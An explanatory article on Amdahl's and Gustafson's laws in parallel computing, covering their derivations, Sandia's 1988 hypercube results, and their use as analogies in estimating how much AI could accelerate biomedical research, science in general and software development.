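# Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law as analogies for AI-accelerated science

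## The two laws in parallel computing

Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law are formulas for how much faster a job gets when only part of it speeds up. Both come from parallel computing, in which many processors work on one program at the same time. Amdahl's law goes back to a 1967 conference talk by Gene Amdahl, then a computer architect at IBM. Under this law, the part that stays slow limits how much faster the whole job can get. Gustafson's law dates from 1988, when John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories pointed out that people with bigger machines take on bigger jobs, and that for those jobs the limit is much higher. Writers on artificial intelligence have since used both laws to argue about how much AI can speed up research.

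A processor is the part of a computer that carries out a program's instructions. Several processors can share a program's work, but only where the pieces do not depend on one another. As Denning (1988) notes in *Speeding Up Parallel Processing*, a computer cannot add two numbers until it has worked out both of them. Steps that must wait for others are called serial, and steps that different processors can do at the same time are called parallel. Most practical programs contain both. A weather simulation can give each processor its own region of the atmosphere, but reading in the settings, loading the program, gathering the results and drawing the map are still serial.

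### Amdahl's argument of 1967

In the 1960s some designers held that the single computer had reached its limits and that large gains could come only from joining many together. Amdahl (1967) replied that for about ten years, some 40% of the instructions in production runs had gone on "data management housekeeping", which means moving data and keeping track of it. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it by a factor of three. Because housekeeping appeared to be serial, it would limit the whole machine to between five and seven times the speed of a single processor, even if a separate processor handled it. This range can be reconstructed by dividing 100 instructions by the number of housekeeping instructions left, which is 20 if the share is halved and about 13 if it is cut by a factor of three, giving limits of 5 and about 7.5.

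Real physical problems reduced parallel performance further. They have irregular boundaries and uneven interiors, and effects travel through them at different speeds, which makes them hard to run efficiently on processors working in lockstep over a regular grid. Amdahl estimated the further loss at roughly three- to tenfold. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless serial speed improves by nearly as much, but expected serial speed to improve because designers had so far removed each bottleneck in the single processor as it arose.

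Amdahl's target was the ILLIAC IV, which Daniel Slotnick defended at the same conference. According to HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl A Personal Tribute* (2015), Amdahl estimated that the operating system would take 25 to 45% of the machine's cycles, and that its 64 processors would therefore deliver only a two- to fourfold gain.

The slides for Amdahl's talk included a formula, HPCwire reports, but the published paper has one figure and no equations, so many accounts credit the formula to later authors. Three years after the talk, Willis Ware reproduced the formula in a report for the RAND Corporation and called it "Amdahl's law". In a late memoir, Amdahl (2013) also returned to the formula as presented in 1967. Almost from the start, people applied the law beyond its original subject. Amdahl never meant the argument to cover machines in which every processor has its own memory and its own stream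 of instructions, and later in life became enthusiastic about them.

### The formula and its ceiling

Speedup means the old time divided by the new time for the same work, so a speedup of 2 means half the time. Take a job that lasts one unit of time on one processor. Let s be the unaccelerated share, the fraction of that time spent on steps that extra processors do not help; in parallel computing its usual name is the serial fraction. The remaining 1 − s divides evenly among N processors and takes (1 − s)/N. The new time is the sum of the two pieces, and so

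speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

As the number of processors N grows, the time taken by the parallel part of a program shrinks towards zero, while the time taken by the serial part stays the same. Under Amdahl's law, the speedup therefore approaches 1/s, where s is the serial share of the original runtime, but never exceeds it.

| Unaccelerated share s | Speedup, N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | Ceiling 1/s |
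|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Adding processors soon yields smaller gains. Once the number of processors N equals 1/s, the speedup is already about half its maximum, so adding more can only roughly double it. With a serial fraction s of 10%, going from 100 processors to 1,000 raises the speedup from 9.2 to 9.9. Even a small serial fraction greatly reduces the speedup on large machines, because near s = 0 the speedup falls with a slope of about N² as s increases. On 1,024 processors, a program with no serial part would run 1,024 times faster, but a serial part of 1% would reduce that to 91 times.

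Real machines do worse than Amdahl's law predicts. Végh (2017), in *How Amdahl's law restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers*, listed the law's assumptions: the parallel pieces all take equally long, coordinating them takes no time, and there are exactly as many pieces as processors. The assumption about coordination matters most. Los Alamos Science's *The Efficiency of Parallel Processing* (1983) added a term for coordination time to the denominator, and this term usually rises with the number of processors. If it keeps rising, each extra processor eventually makes the job slower.

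The derivation does not depend on processors. *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2007) stated the general form, in which the same expression gives the overall speedup when any fraction of a job is sped up by any factor, by whatever means. N is then the number of times faster the improved steps become. Végh likewise held that the law covers any activity that people can partly do in parallel, in computing or elsewhere, provided that the fractions are measured in time and not in instructions. Suppose a letter takes three days to write and seven to arrive. Writing it a hundred times faster cuts the total from ten days to 7.03, a speedup of 1.42, and writing it instantly would raise the speedup only to 1.43.

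Once the fast part is fast enough, extra resources should go to the slow part, even if they speed it up inefficiently. Hill and Marty worked this out for a computer chip with room for 256 small processors, assuming that a processor given four times the resources runs only twice as fast. For a program that is 97.5% parallel, small processors alone cannot exceed a speedup of 40, however many there are. A chip made of equal, somewhat larger processors reaches 51.2. A chip with one very large processor for the serial steps and many small ones for everything else reaches 125. The large processor shortens the time that all the others sit idle, which makes up for its inefficient use of resources.

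### Gustafson's larger jobs

By the mid-1980s manufacturers were selling machines with hundreds or thousands of processors, and Amdahl's law was the standard reason for doubting them. Denning recounts that in 1986 Alan Karp of IBM offered $100 to anyone who could make a practical program run more than 200 times faster in parallel than on one processor. Under Amdahl's law, 200 is the maximum speedup for a program with a serial fraction of half a percent. A Sandia team won the money with a 1,024-processor NCUBE/ten.

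*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speedups on 1,024 processors of 1,021 for the stresses in a beam, 1,020 for a surface wave running into baffles and 1,016 for an unstable fluid flow. It put the serial fractions at 0.4 to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives speedups of only about 110 to 200. Newspapers reported that a basic law of computing had been overturned. According to Denning, researchers in the field were less surprised because many of them were close to similar results.

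Gustafson's explanation was that Amdahl's formula assumes a job of fixed size, but hardly anyone outside academic research runs the same job on machines of different sizes. An engineer with a more powerful machine uses a finer grid, more time steps or more detailed physics, and adjusts them until the run fits the time available, perhaps an afternoon or a night. The run time therefore stays roughly constant while the job grows. Nearly all of that growth is in the parallel part, because loading the program, starting up, and reading and writing data take about as long for a large simulation as for a small one.

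The derivation therefore starts from the parallel machine and works backwards. Let a run on N processors last one unit of time, and let s' be the fraction of that run spent on serial steps. The other 1 − s' is time in which all N processors are busy. A single processor would need s' for the serial steps, as before, and N(1 − s') for the rest. Dividing the one time by the other gives

scaled speedup = s' + N(1 − s').

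Gustafson credited the formula to a Sandia colleague, E. Barsis. The speedup falls gradually in a straight line as the serial fraction, s', rises. With 1,024 processors, a serial fraction of 1% lowers it from 1,024 to about 1,014. Amdahl's measure is called fixed-size speedup because the job stays the same size. Programmers also use "strong scaling" for running the same problem on a bigger machine and "weak scaling" for running a bigger problem on it. Simon Fraser University's course slides *Parallelism and Heterogenity Scaling Laws* use these terms.

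*Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube* (Gustafson, Montry and Benner, 1988) reports both a fixed-size and a scaled speedup for each program. The team first ran the wave simulation on a grid of 192 by 192 points. One processor took 12,780 seconds, about three and a half hours, and all 1,024 took 20 seconds, a fixed-size speedup of 637. Then they gave each processor a 192-by-192 patch, which made a grid of 6,144 by 6,144 points. That run took 12,824 seconds, almost exactly as long as one processor had taken on the small grid, with 1,024 times as many points. They estimated that a single processor would have needed five months for the larger grid, a scaled speedup of 1,020.

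| Program | Fixed-size speedup | Scaled speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Surface wave | 637 | 1,020 |
| Fluid flow | 519 | 1,009 |
| Beam | 502 | 1,019 |

(The scaled figures differ slightly from those in Gustafson's note.) Even on jobs of fixed size, the machine ran more than 500 times faster, enough to beat Karp's challenge without changing how speedup was measured. The serial fractions for these jobs were 0.06 to 0.1%, far below what sceptics had thought typical.

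Part of the reason was that some steps thought to be serial could be done in parallel. The obvious way to load a program is for the host computer to send a copy to each processor in turn. The Sandia team instead had each processor that already held a copy pass it to another, so the number of copies doubled every round and ten rounds reached all 1,024 processors. On half the machine, this cut loading time from 61 seconds to 1.3. The serial fraction of a job depends on the method used, and a better method can lower it.

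The team calculated the five-month figure rather than measuring it directly, because no single processor on the machine had enough memory to hold the large grid. They measured how much time the processors lost to overhead and worked back from that. A more important limit on the scaled figures is that 1,024 times the work does not produce 1,024 times the result. Denning noted that for many scientific methods the work grows faster than the size of the problem, so doubling the size may take four times as many processors.

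In the Sandia runs, Gustafson's constant running time held for a set number of steps but not for a finished answer. A finer grid requires shorter time steps, so the large wave simulation, with 32 times as many points along each side, covered only 1/32 of the physical time in the same number of steps. To follow the wave for as long as the small run did, the machine would have had to take 32 times as many steps in sequence, and a run that took an afternoon would have taken nearly five days. The small version of the beam program reached its answer in four and a half hours on one processor. The largest would have needed more than a week on all 1,024, and the team did not run it to the end.

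### One law, two serial fractions

Amdahl's and Gustafson's formulas appear to conflict because they use "serial fraction" for different quantities. Amdahl's s is the serial share of the running time on one processor, while Gustafson's s' is the serial share of the running time on the parallel machine, which is larger because the parallel steps take less time there. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, Shi (1996) showed that a simple conversion turns one formula into the other and concluded that they are two formulations of one law.

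Suppose a job takes 100 seconds on 100 processors and one of those seconds is serial, so that s' = 0.01. Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of 0.01 + 100 × 0.99 = 99.01. One processor would take 1 second for the serial steps and 9,900 seconds for the rest, so the serial share of its time is 1/9,901, or about 0.0001. Amdahl's formula with s = 1/9,901 and N = 100 also gives 99.01. The two laws appear to conflict only when 0.01 is put into Amdahl's formula, which then gives 50.3, the correct speedup for a much smaller job.

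In general,

s = s' / (s' + N(1 − s')).

Substituting s = s'/(s' + N(1 − s')) into the denominator of Amdahl's formula, s + (1 − s)/N, gives (s' + (1 − s'))/(s' + N(1 − s')), or 1/(s' + N(1 − s')). The speedup is the reciprocal, s' + N(1 − s'), which is Gustafson's formula.

The contrast in Gustafson's note comes from the same slip. Shi pointed out that the 0.4 to 0.8% were values of s'. They correspond to an s of 0.0004 to 0.0008%, for which Amdahl's formula predicts the speedups of 1,020 to 1,016 that the machine achieved, so the figures of 110 to 200 never applied to any run at Sandia. The Sandia team had made the conversion themselves within months of the note. Gustafson and colleagues give the large wave run an s' of 0.0034 and an s of about 0.000003, or 44 seconds of overhead in 13.1 million. Denning also wrote in 1988 that both measures follow from Amdahl's law once one specifies how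 problem size depends on the number of processors.

Shi also warned against concluding from the straight line that speedup rises forever. It does so only if s' stays constant as N grows, but for a job of fixed size s' rises. A program with s = 1% spends half its running time on serial steps with 100 processors and 91% with 1,000, which leaves most of the 1,000 processors idle for most of the run.

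The two laws are algebraically consistent, but Gustafson's argument applies to a job only if people enlarge the job when they can and its serial part stays the same size when they do. If the serial part grows in proportion to the rest of the job, the serial share s never falls, and a job with a serial share of 1% can't be sped up more than 100 times, however large it becomes. In the Sandia programs, the serial part of each time step stayed nearly the same size because the programs divided space into patches that needed to exchange data only with their neighbours. Denning did not expect this to hold in general. In his example, a program first looks for short contours in separate patches of a picture, which keeps every processor busy. It then joins the contours across patches, which leaves processors idle if their patches contain few contours.

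### When the job grows by some other amount

Amdahl's job does not grow at all, and Gustafson's parallel part grows exactly N times. Sun and Ni (1992), in *Scalable Problems and Memory-Bounded Speedup*, allowed any amount of growth. In their model the limit on the job is the machine's memory, which rises with the number of processors, and users fill whatever memory they have. If the parallel work grows by a factor G while the serial work stays the same, then

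speedup = (s + G(1 − s)) / (s + G(1 − s)/N),

where s is the serial share of the original job on one processor. Setting G = 1 gives Amdahl's law and setting G = N gives Gustafson's. The table takes s = 1% and N = 100.

| Growth of the parallel work, G | Running time (original job on one processor = 1) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Amdahl) | 0.02 | 50.3 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 90.9 |
| 100 (Gustafson) | 1.00 | 99.0 |
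| 1,000 | 9.91 | 99.9 |

When growth is between 1 and N, the model's speedup falls between those of the two laws, and a modest enlargement recovers most of the lost speedup. Sun and Ni expected growth to be N or more in most cases. Multiplying two square matrices is a typical example. If each has n rows, the memory needed is proportional to n² and the work to n³, so a hundred times the memory allows a thousand times the work. This gives the highest speedup in the table, but the user waits ten times as long as for the original job.

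The amount of work can also stop growing as processors are added. If communication between processors is so slow that each must keep its own full copy of one of the tables, the copies fill the new memory. Sun and Ni showed that the work on square tables can then grow at most about 5.2-fold, however many processors the machine has. If 1% of the original job is serial, the speedup is again limited, to about 515 instead of the 100 given by Amdahl's law.

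## The argument that slow steps cap the speed of science

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicts that AI will fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggests that designing a drug, which now takes ten years on average, might take months or even weeks. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, quote both forecasts but warn that experiments and clinical trials may hold back overall productivity for a long time, even if AI transforms other stages of research. Under Amdahl's law, drug design can go from ten years to one month, a speedup of 120, only if the steps that AI leaves unchanged now take no more than one month of the ten years.

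### What the terms stand for in research

Amdahl's law needs no new algebra for research. Only the meanings of its terms change.

| Parallel computing | Research with AI |
|---|---|
| Processors | AI systems that do the thinking |
| Running time | Calendar time from the start of the work to the result |
| Serial part | Steps that AI does not speed up |
| Parallel part | Steps that AI does speed up |
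| Number of processors, N | How many times faster those steps become |
| Program | A research project, or the progress of a whole field |

The term "serial part" changes meaning more than the table suggests. In computing, it means the steps that cannot be split among processors, while in the research analogy it means whatever AI does not speed up. Writers usually switch between the two meanings without saying so, though a step can have either property without the other.

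When each thought in a chain of reasoning depends on the one before, a thousand AI systems cannot divide the work, but one system that thinks faster can finish it sooner. Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that a system that thinks 100 times faster than a person could fit a year of such reasoning into a few days, and that the gain would come from clock speed, not parallelism. Ten nurses can divide the work of drawing blood from 200 volunteers, but faster thinking does not speed it up. Nobody can divide or shorten a three-month wait to see whether a treatment's effect lasts. Anyone who applies Amdahl's law to AI therefore has to show both that research steps depend on one another and that they stay slow when thinking speeds up.

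The argument also depends on what counts as the job, because people apply Amdahl's law to both single projects and whole fields. For a single project, running time means latency, the time from start to result. A field has thousands of projects under way at once, and people usually ask about its throughput, the total number of results those projects produce per year.

### Estimates from assumed shares

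The simplest version of the argument is to assume that AI can't speed up a certain share of the work, then apply Amdahl's law. Steve Newman did this to criticise *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, and others have done it for science in general.

In 2026 the journal Nature published papers on two AI systems that propose hypotheses and analyse data, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin. Blekhman replied in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that such systems speed up steps that were seldom the slow ones. A successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. Recruiting people for a clinical study takes years, and breeding mice with the right genes takes many months. Ethics boards, data agreements, visas and peer review add further delays. Blekhman calculates that if reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of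 a project, making them 100 times faster saves less than 5% of the project's time. The exact saving is 4.95%, a speedup of 1.052, and making them instant would raise the speedup only to 1.053.

The 5% is only an illustration, and it leaves out some of the work Blekhman says AI can do, such as analysing data, building models and editing text. Blekhman's best evidence is Capable, a San Francisco startup that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six modules in its platform is AI-based drug design. To reach 24 hours, Capable also built its own animal facility, had its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman takes this as proof that the laboratory was the bottleneck, which seems right, but it also shows that people can shorten laboratory steps when they have reason to.

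In November 2025, Duraisamy's *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* applied Amdahl's formula to whole fields. Duraisamy, who works on turbulence, sorts what slows a field into five categories: deep insight, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification, which includes regulation and peer review. AI mainly helps with the first two. Duraisamy guesses that AI can address 90% of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, which gives a speedup of 10. AI has since solved several famous open problems in that field. For commercial aviation, where companies have to build and test prototypes, convince regulators and replace fleets worth hundreds of billions of dollars, Duraisamy guesses 30%, which gives a speedup of about 1.4.

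Both results are upper limits, and mathematics would approach a tenfold speedup only if AI did the addressable part about 100 times faster. Another example in the essay is easy to misread because making 40% of the work 90 times faster speeds up the whole by 65% but reduces the time by just under 40%. A more serious problem is that Duraisamy uses shares of bottlenecks, whereas Amdahl's law requires shares of time. A shortage of capital may stop a project or make it smaller, but in neither case does the shortage have a duration that can be added to the others. Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic and warns that the proportions could change once AI crosses some threshold.

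Liang also arrives at a ceiling of 10, for biology, but from nearly opposite assumptions. In Liang's model the slow part is judgement, the share of decisions that an AI system cannot predict from what it already knows. If about 90% of scientific labour is routine work, such as running assays (standard laboratory measurements) and screening compounds, and the other 10% is a chain of insights, the ceiling is 10. Liang presents this as the explanation for Amodei's forecast, but the fit is poor because science reaches that limit only if routine work takes no time at all. With the tenfold speedup of routine work that Liang calls plausible, science as a whole goes only 5.3 times faster, and a century of progress takes 19 years. Liang's own remark about clock speed also implies that faster thinking would shorten the chain of insights. Blekhman counts assays, which Liang treats as fast, among the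 slow steps. Earlier in the paper, Liang even excludes laboratory experiments and trials from the model as a separate delay.

### A biomedical project step by step

A more detailed attempt comes from the Medical University of Vienna. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2026), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, reviewed reports of AI speeding up research, calculated the effect on a model project and surveyed eight biomedical researchers. Their formula is Amdahl's law in months instead of fractions:

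total research time = compressible time / acceleration factor + non-compressible time.

Compressible time is time that AI or robots can shorten. Non-compressible time is time that biology fixes, such as how long cells or a tumour take to grow.

The model project is hypothetical and lasts 36 months, about as long as a PhD. It consists of 24 months of thinking and writing, 9 months of laboratory work that robots could speed up, and 3 months of waiting for biology. If thinking and writing become 100 times faster and nothing else changes, the project takes 12.2 months, a speedup of about 3. If the laboratory work also becomes 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, a speedup of 10. Hebenstreit and colleagues believe that current tools can double the speed of thinking, writing and laboratory work, which would shorten the project to 19.5 months, a speedup of 1.8.

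Faster information processing gives only the threefold gain, and the rest of the tenfold gain depends on robots. MedUni Vienna's announcement, *Potential and limitations of AI in biomedical research* (2026), however, credits the tenfold gain to compressible tasks, which it describes as mainly information processing. The tenfold figure also depends heavily on the researchers' assumption that biology prevents three of the twelve laboratory months from being shortened. If only one month could not be shortened, the same calculation would give a speedup of 21. With six such months the speedup would be 5.6, and with none it would be 50.

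The acceleration factors come from 20 estimates in 16 publications. Most estimates were either below 3 or far higher, and Hebenstreit and colleagues based their future scenario on the high group. That group includes three estimates for thinking. One is for PaperQA2, an AI system that wrote Wikipedia-style articles in 8 minutes, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours. The high estimates for laboratory work include one for a robot chemist that ran 688 experiments in eight days. Doing them by hand, at half a day each, would have taken about 40 times as long. However, the robot handled 16 samples at a time, so this is largely a gain in throughput. A researcher who needs the result of one experiment before planning the next would gain less. Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge that such systems save time mainly by running experiments in parallel and operating continuously, yet their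 formula uses the factor as if each experiment became faster.

They divide a project into nine steps and count only one, carrying out the experiments, as physical. They class the other eight as cognitive and say these can become 100 times faster. The eight include ethics approval and publication, where most of the time is not spent thinking. In one study they cite, peer review took 17 weeks, while another found that reviewers spend about six hours on a review in each round. Even if AI wrote the review in minutes, the journal could still take 17 weeks. For these two steps, the survey form made the 100-fold figure conditional on institutions also adapting.

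The eight respondents had led projects published in top journals between 2020 and 2025. Each said how long every step of their project took, then judged whether the assumed speedup would be realistic for that project if everyone involved, including reviewers and ethics committees, had very capable AI. The averages below are calculated from the individual answers, which appear in an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025).

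| Step | Average months | Share of project | Respondents who found the assumed speedup too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the literature | 2.9 | 4% | 5 of 8 |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 3.8 | 5% | 7 of 8 |
| Designing experiments | 4.6 | 6% | 7 of 7 |
| Ethics approval and permits | 2.3 | 3% | 1 of 7 |
| Carrying out experiments | 19.9 | 27% | 7 of 8 |
| Analysing data | 12.4 | 17% | 3 of 8 |
| Interpreting results | 5.9 | 8% | 5 of 8 |
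| Writing the paper | 7.1 | 10% | 2 of 8 |
| Publication | 13.6 | 19% | 3 of 8 |

The average project lasted 72 months, twice as long as the model project. Work on literature and hypotheses took 9% of that time, nearly double Blekhman's figure, but this hardly changes the conclusion. The result depends much more on which other steps are assumed to speed up. The next table applies the Vienna formula to the average project, with laboratory work 25 times faster and all other accelerated steps 100 times faster. A quarter of laboratory time is not accelerated, as in the model project.

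| What speeds up | Months | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Literature and hypotheses only | 65.8 | 1.1 |
| All thinking and writing | 36.1 | 2.0 |
| Thinking, writing and laboratory work | 21.8 | 3.3 |
| Thinking, writing, ethics approval and publication | 20.4 | 3.5 |
| All of these | 6.1 | 11.9 |

Quicker approval and publication would speed up these projects about as much as a robotic laboratory would. Either one alone raises the speedup from 2 to around 3.4, and the two together raise it to 11.9. These figures leave out the wait for funding, which is not among the nine steps. If each project first had to wait 15 months for a grant, the middle of Blekhman's range, the combined speedup would drop to 4.1.

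The respondents' doubts also lower the estimate. They were most sceptical about experiments, but nearly as sceptical about hypotheses, which nothing physical slows down. If every step outside the laboratory became 10 times faster instead of 100, the speedup would fall from 11.9 to 6.7. Opinions on biological and physical time limits ranged from insignificant to crucial, presumably because the projects differed. One respondent had needed blood from 200 people, and another had to measure an effect three months after an intervention. There were only eight respondents, and one advised against giving their own estimates much weight, so the averages are more useful as a worked example than as a measurement of biomedicine.

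All eight respondents agreed that "scientific community assimilation" would be at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial. MedUni Vienna describes this as the community's ability to adopt new tools, but the survey form defined it as the rate at which scientists can absorb, check and build on a much larger volume of findings. That rate would limit the throughput of a whole field, so it does not belong in a formula for how long one project takes.

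### The five premises

Stated in full, the argument that slow steps cap the speed of science needs five premises:

1. The times of the steps add up to the time of the whole.
2. The slow steps stay slow.
3. Every result needs the same amount of each step as before.
4. The amount of research that people attempt stays fixed.
5. The shares measured today will still hold later.

If all five premises are true, the conclusion follows by arithmetic. Suppose that slow steps take up a share s of the time needed to produce a result. If the result still needs as many slow steps, and each takes as long as before, together they still take s times the old total. Because the times of all the steps add up, the project must take at least that long, so its speedup cannot exceed 1/s. If scientists attempt only the research they would have attempted anyway, they finish it at most 1/s times as fast, so the number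 of results per year rises by at most the same factor. If today's shares still hold in the future, today's s gives the future ceiling. The premises are assumptions about science, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The durations of the steps add up to the length of the project only if the steps do not overlap. The Vienna survey required respondents to make the nine durations sum to the project's length, so it could not have found a different total. One respondent objected that revisions belonged under two headings. Hebenstreit and colleagues concede that their sequence of steps leaves out both simultaneous work by team members and idle periods, but they expect the two errors to partly cancel out.

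Amdahl's law adds up the time each step takes, whereas Agrawal and colleagues model the productivity of science as the product of four terms, which cover generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing. A hundredfold gain in any one term therefore raises productivity a hundredfold, with no ceiling, although they too write of bottlenecks. The results differ because their model measures knowledge rather than time, and a better question can make every experiment more valuable without making any of them shorter.

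Institutions could speed up some of the slow steps. Biology determines how long a three-month follow-up takes, but a funding agency could shorten the 12 to 18 months it takes for a grant. Blekhman wants agencies to decide in four weeks and journals to publish in two, and the "yet" in the essay's title suggests that the slow steps may not stay slow. On this reading, the ceiling applies to what AI achieves while institutions carry on as before.

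The premise that every result needs the same amount of each step rules out doing fewer experiments. Hebenstreit and colleagues adopted it deliberately. They did not consider replacing experiments with simulations or using AI to choose which experiments are worth doing, because such changes are hard to predict. One of their respondents had spent 12 months in the laboratory optimising the wrong thing. Noticing the mistake at the start would have saved a year without making any experiment faster, though the respondent was unsure whether AI would have noticed it.

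Assuming a fixed amount of research is like Amdahl's assumption of a fixed-size job, and it is open to Gustafson's objection that people with more capacity take on more work. Neither the Vienna calculation nor Duraisamy's provides evidence for or against that objection.

Finally, slow steps will take up a larger share of project time as AI speeds up the other steps. In the Vienna model, biology takes 8% of the project before acceleration and 83% after it. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, much like the two serial fractions in parallel computing. The 8% gives a ceiling of 12 on the speedup compared with research before AI, and the 83% gives a ceiling of 1.2 on any further speedup. A survey of projects that already rely on AI would therefore find that slow steps take a large share of the time, which implies a low ceiling, even if research had become ten times faster.

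## The reply that research grows to use cheap thinking

Many who expect AI to speed up science a great deal reject the premise that the amount of research stays fixed, just as Gustafson rejected a fixed problem size in computing. They argue that when AI lowers the cost of thinking, scientists will do far more of it, and the slow steps will make up only a small share of a much larger job.

### Gustafson's reply applied to AI

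The reply often comes up in online debates about how fast AI will advance. Its supporters complain that people who cite Amdahl's law consider only how extra resources help solve old problems more efficiently, and forget that they also make new problems practical. Suppose a historian has an AI system search 40,000 letters for a single name, which she would never have done herself. Comparing how long the search takes with and without AI misses the gain, because nobody would have started it without AI.

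*Amdahl, Gustafson, coding agents, and you* (Hochstein, 2026) applies the reply to coding agents, AI systems that write and test software largely on their own. Hochstein expects programmers to do as Gustafson's engineers did and use the time they save to do more work. The argument rests on the "law of stretched systems", a principle from research on how people and machines work together, which holds that people push every system to the limit of its capacity. A programmer who has set an agent to work turns to something else until the agent needs attention.

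Hochstein then returns to Amdahl's law. Somebody has to tell the agents what to do and fit their work together, which takes continuous effort. People will therefore keep adding agents until human coordination becomes the bottleneck. Steve Yegge's Gas Town project is an experiment in letting agents coordinate other agents, but Hochstein is pessimistic about it and expects human engineers to keep coordinating them for the foreseeable future.

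Amodei made a related remark at an Anthropic briefing in New York in May 2026. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports him saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, the other 10% "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them about ten times as productive. Amodei credited the argument to the economists Alex Imas and Torsten Slok. It resembles the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that people burned more coal once steam engines used it more efficiently.

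The figure of ten in Amodei's remark is Amdahl's ceiling, although the remark sounds like Gustafson's reply. Suppose a job takes ten hours, and AI can do nine hours of the work instantly, but only a person can do the remaining hour. In ten hours, a person with AI can finish ten such jobs. Each job still needs an hour of human work, so the human work grows tenfold along with everything else. The human share of each job is s = 0.1, which makes Amdahl's limit 1/s = 10. To do better than ten, people would have to change the job so that there are more than nine hours of work AI can do for each hour of human work.

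Gustafson's engineers could do exactly that, because a finer grid added a great deal of parallel work and hardly any serial work. The finer grid also gave them a better answer, and they were content to wait as long for it as before. The reply therefore carries over to research only on three conditions:

1. The thinking grows while the slow work does not.
2. The larger job is worth proportionally more than the old one.
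3. People want more from the same waiting time, and do not mainly want the old result sooner.

### What takes the place of a finer grid

Scientists can use extra thinking in several ways, and some of these create much more slow work than others.

Reanalysis needs no new data. A social scientist can repeat an analysis with a different statistical model, or with one country left out, to see whether the result holds. Researchers call these repeats robustness checks. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, among social scientists who did not yet use such tools. Anthropic gave 400 of them two months of free access and surveyed them and a control group over six months. Of those with access, 39% used AI for robustness checks, compared with 28% of the control group.

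Searches can also widen with little extra effort if a computer can do the testing. Google's *Gemini for Science* describes a prototype that writes thousands of variations of a program and scores them in parallel. This is the closest match to the finer grid, because the number of tests can grow as easily as the number of ideas. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Google economist Mihai Codreanu says that computational fields can go from hypothesis to result without leaving the computer, although they still need computing power, good data and reliable benchmarks.

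Generating more hypotheses does not remove the need to test them when the test is physical. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes how José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tried Co-Scientist in 2024. His team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance, and had not published the answer. Within two days Co-Scientist returned five possible explanations and ranked the team's own first. A laboratory that did not already know the answer would still have had to do the experiments, with five candidates to consider. The ranking would have led it to the right one in this case, but a single success does not establish how often the top candidate is correct.

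### When the slow work grows too

Sun and Ni's formula lets the parallel work, here the thinking, grow by any factor G but keeps the serial work fixed. To cover all these cases, the slow work must be able to grow too, by a factor H. If slow steps took a share s of the original project and AI makes the thinking N times faster, the larger project would take Hs + G(1 − s) without AI and takes Hs + G(1 − s)/N with it. Therefore

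speedup = (Hs + G(1 − s)) / (Hs + G(1 − s)/N).

When H = 1, this is Sun and Ni's formula, which includes both Amdahl's law and Gustafson's. If thinking and slow work both grow N-fold, the common factor cancels and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, however large the project. The table is for a project that is half slow steps (s = 0.5), with AI that thinks 100 times faster.

| Growth of thinking, G | Growth of slow work, H | Time with AI (old project = 1) | Speedup |
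|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (Amdahl) | 0.505 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.55 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 1 (Gustafson) | 1.00 | 50.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.50 | 34.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.50 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 100 (Amdahl again) | 50.5 | 1.98 |

The bottom row describes a laboratory in which every new idea needs its own experiment. Suppose each idea used to take six months of thought and six months of laboratory work. AI cuts the thought to about two days, but the experiment still takes six months. Working through 100 ideas in sequence would take 50.5 years instead of 100. The laboratory tests almost twice as many ideas a year as before, whether one idea is waiting or 100.

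Because a common factor cancels, only the ratio G/H affects the speedup. It measures how much more thinking goes with each unit of slow work. If AI became infinitely fast while this ratio stayed put, the speedup would approach

ceiling = 1 + (G/H)(1 − s)/s.

For the half-slow project, the speedup cannot exceed 1 + G/H, where G/H is the amount of thought put into each experiment relative to before. The limit is 2 for a laboratory that puts no more thought into each experiment than before, and 11 for one that puts in ten times as much. Gustafson's reply therefore raises the limit only as far as scientists find ways to use more thinking per experiment.

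Software firms offer a large test of whether the amount of slow work stays the same when fast work grows. Chen and Stratton (*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, 2026) tracked 718 firms through 300 million recorded events, such as code changes and calendar entries, and compared those that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding assistants and coding agents both raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output rose by less. With agents, the delay came from code review, in which colleagues check each change before it is added to the codebase. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

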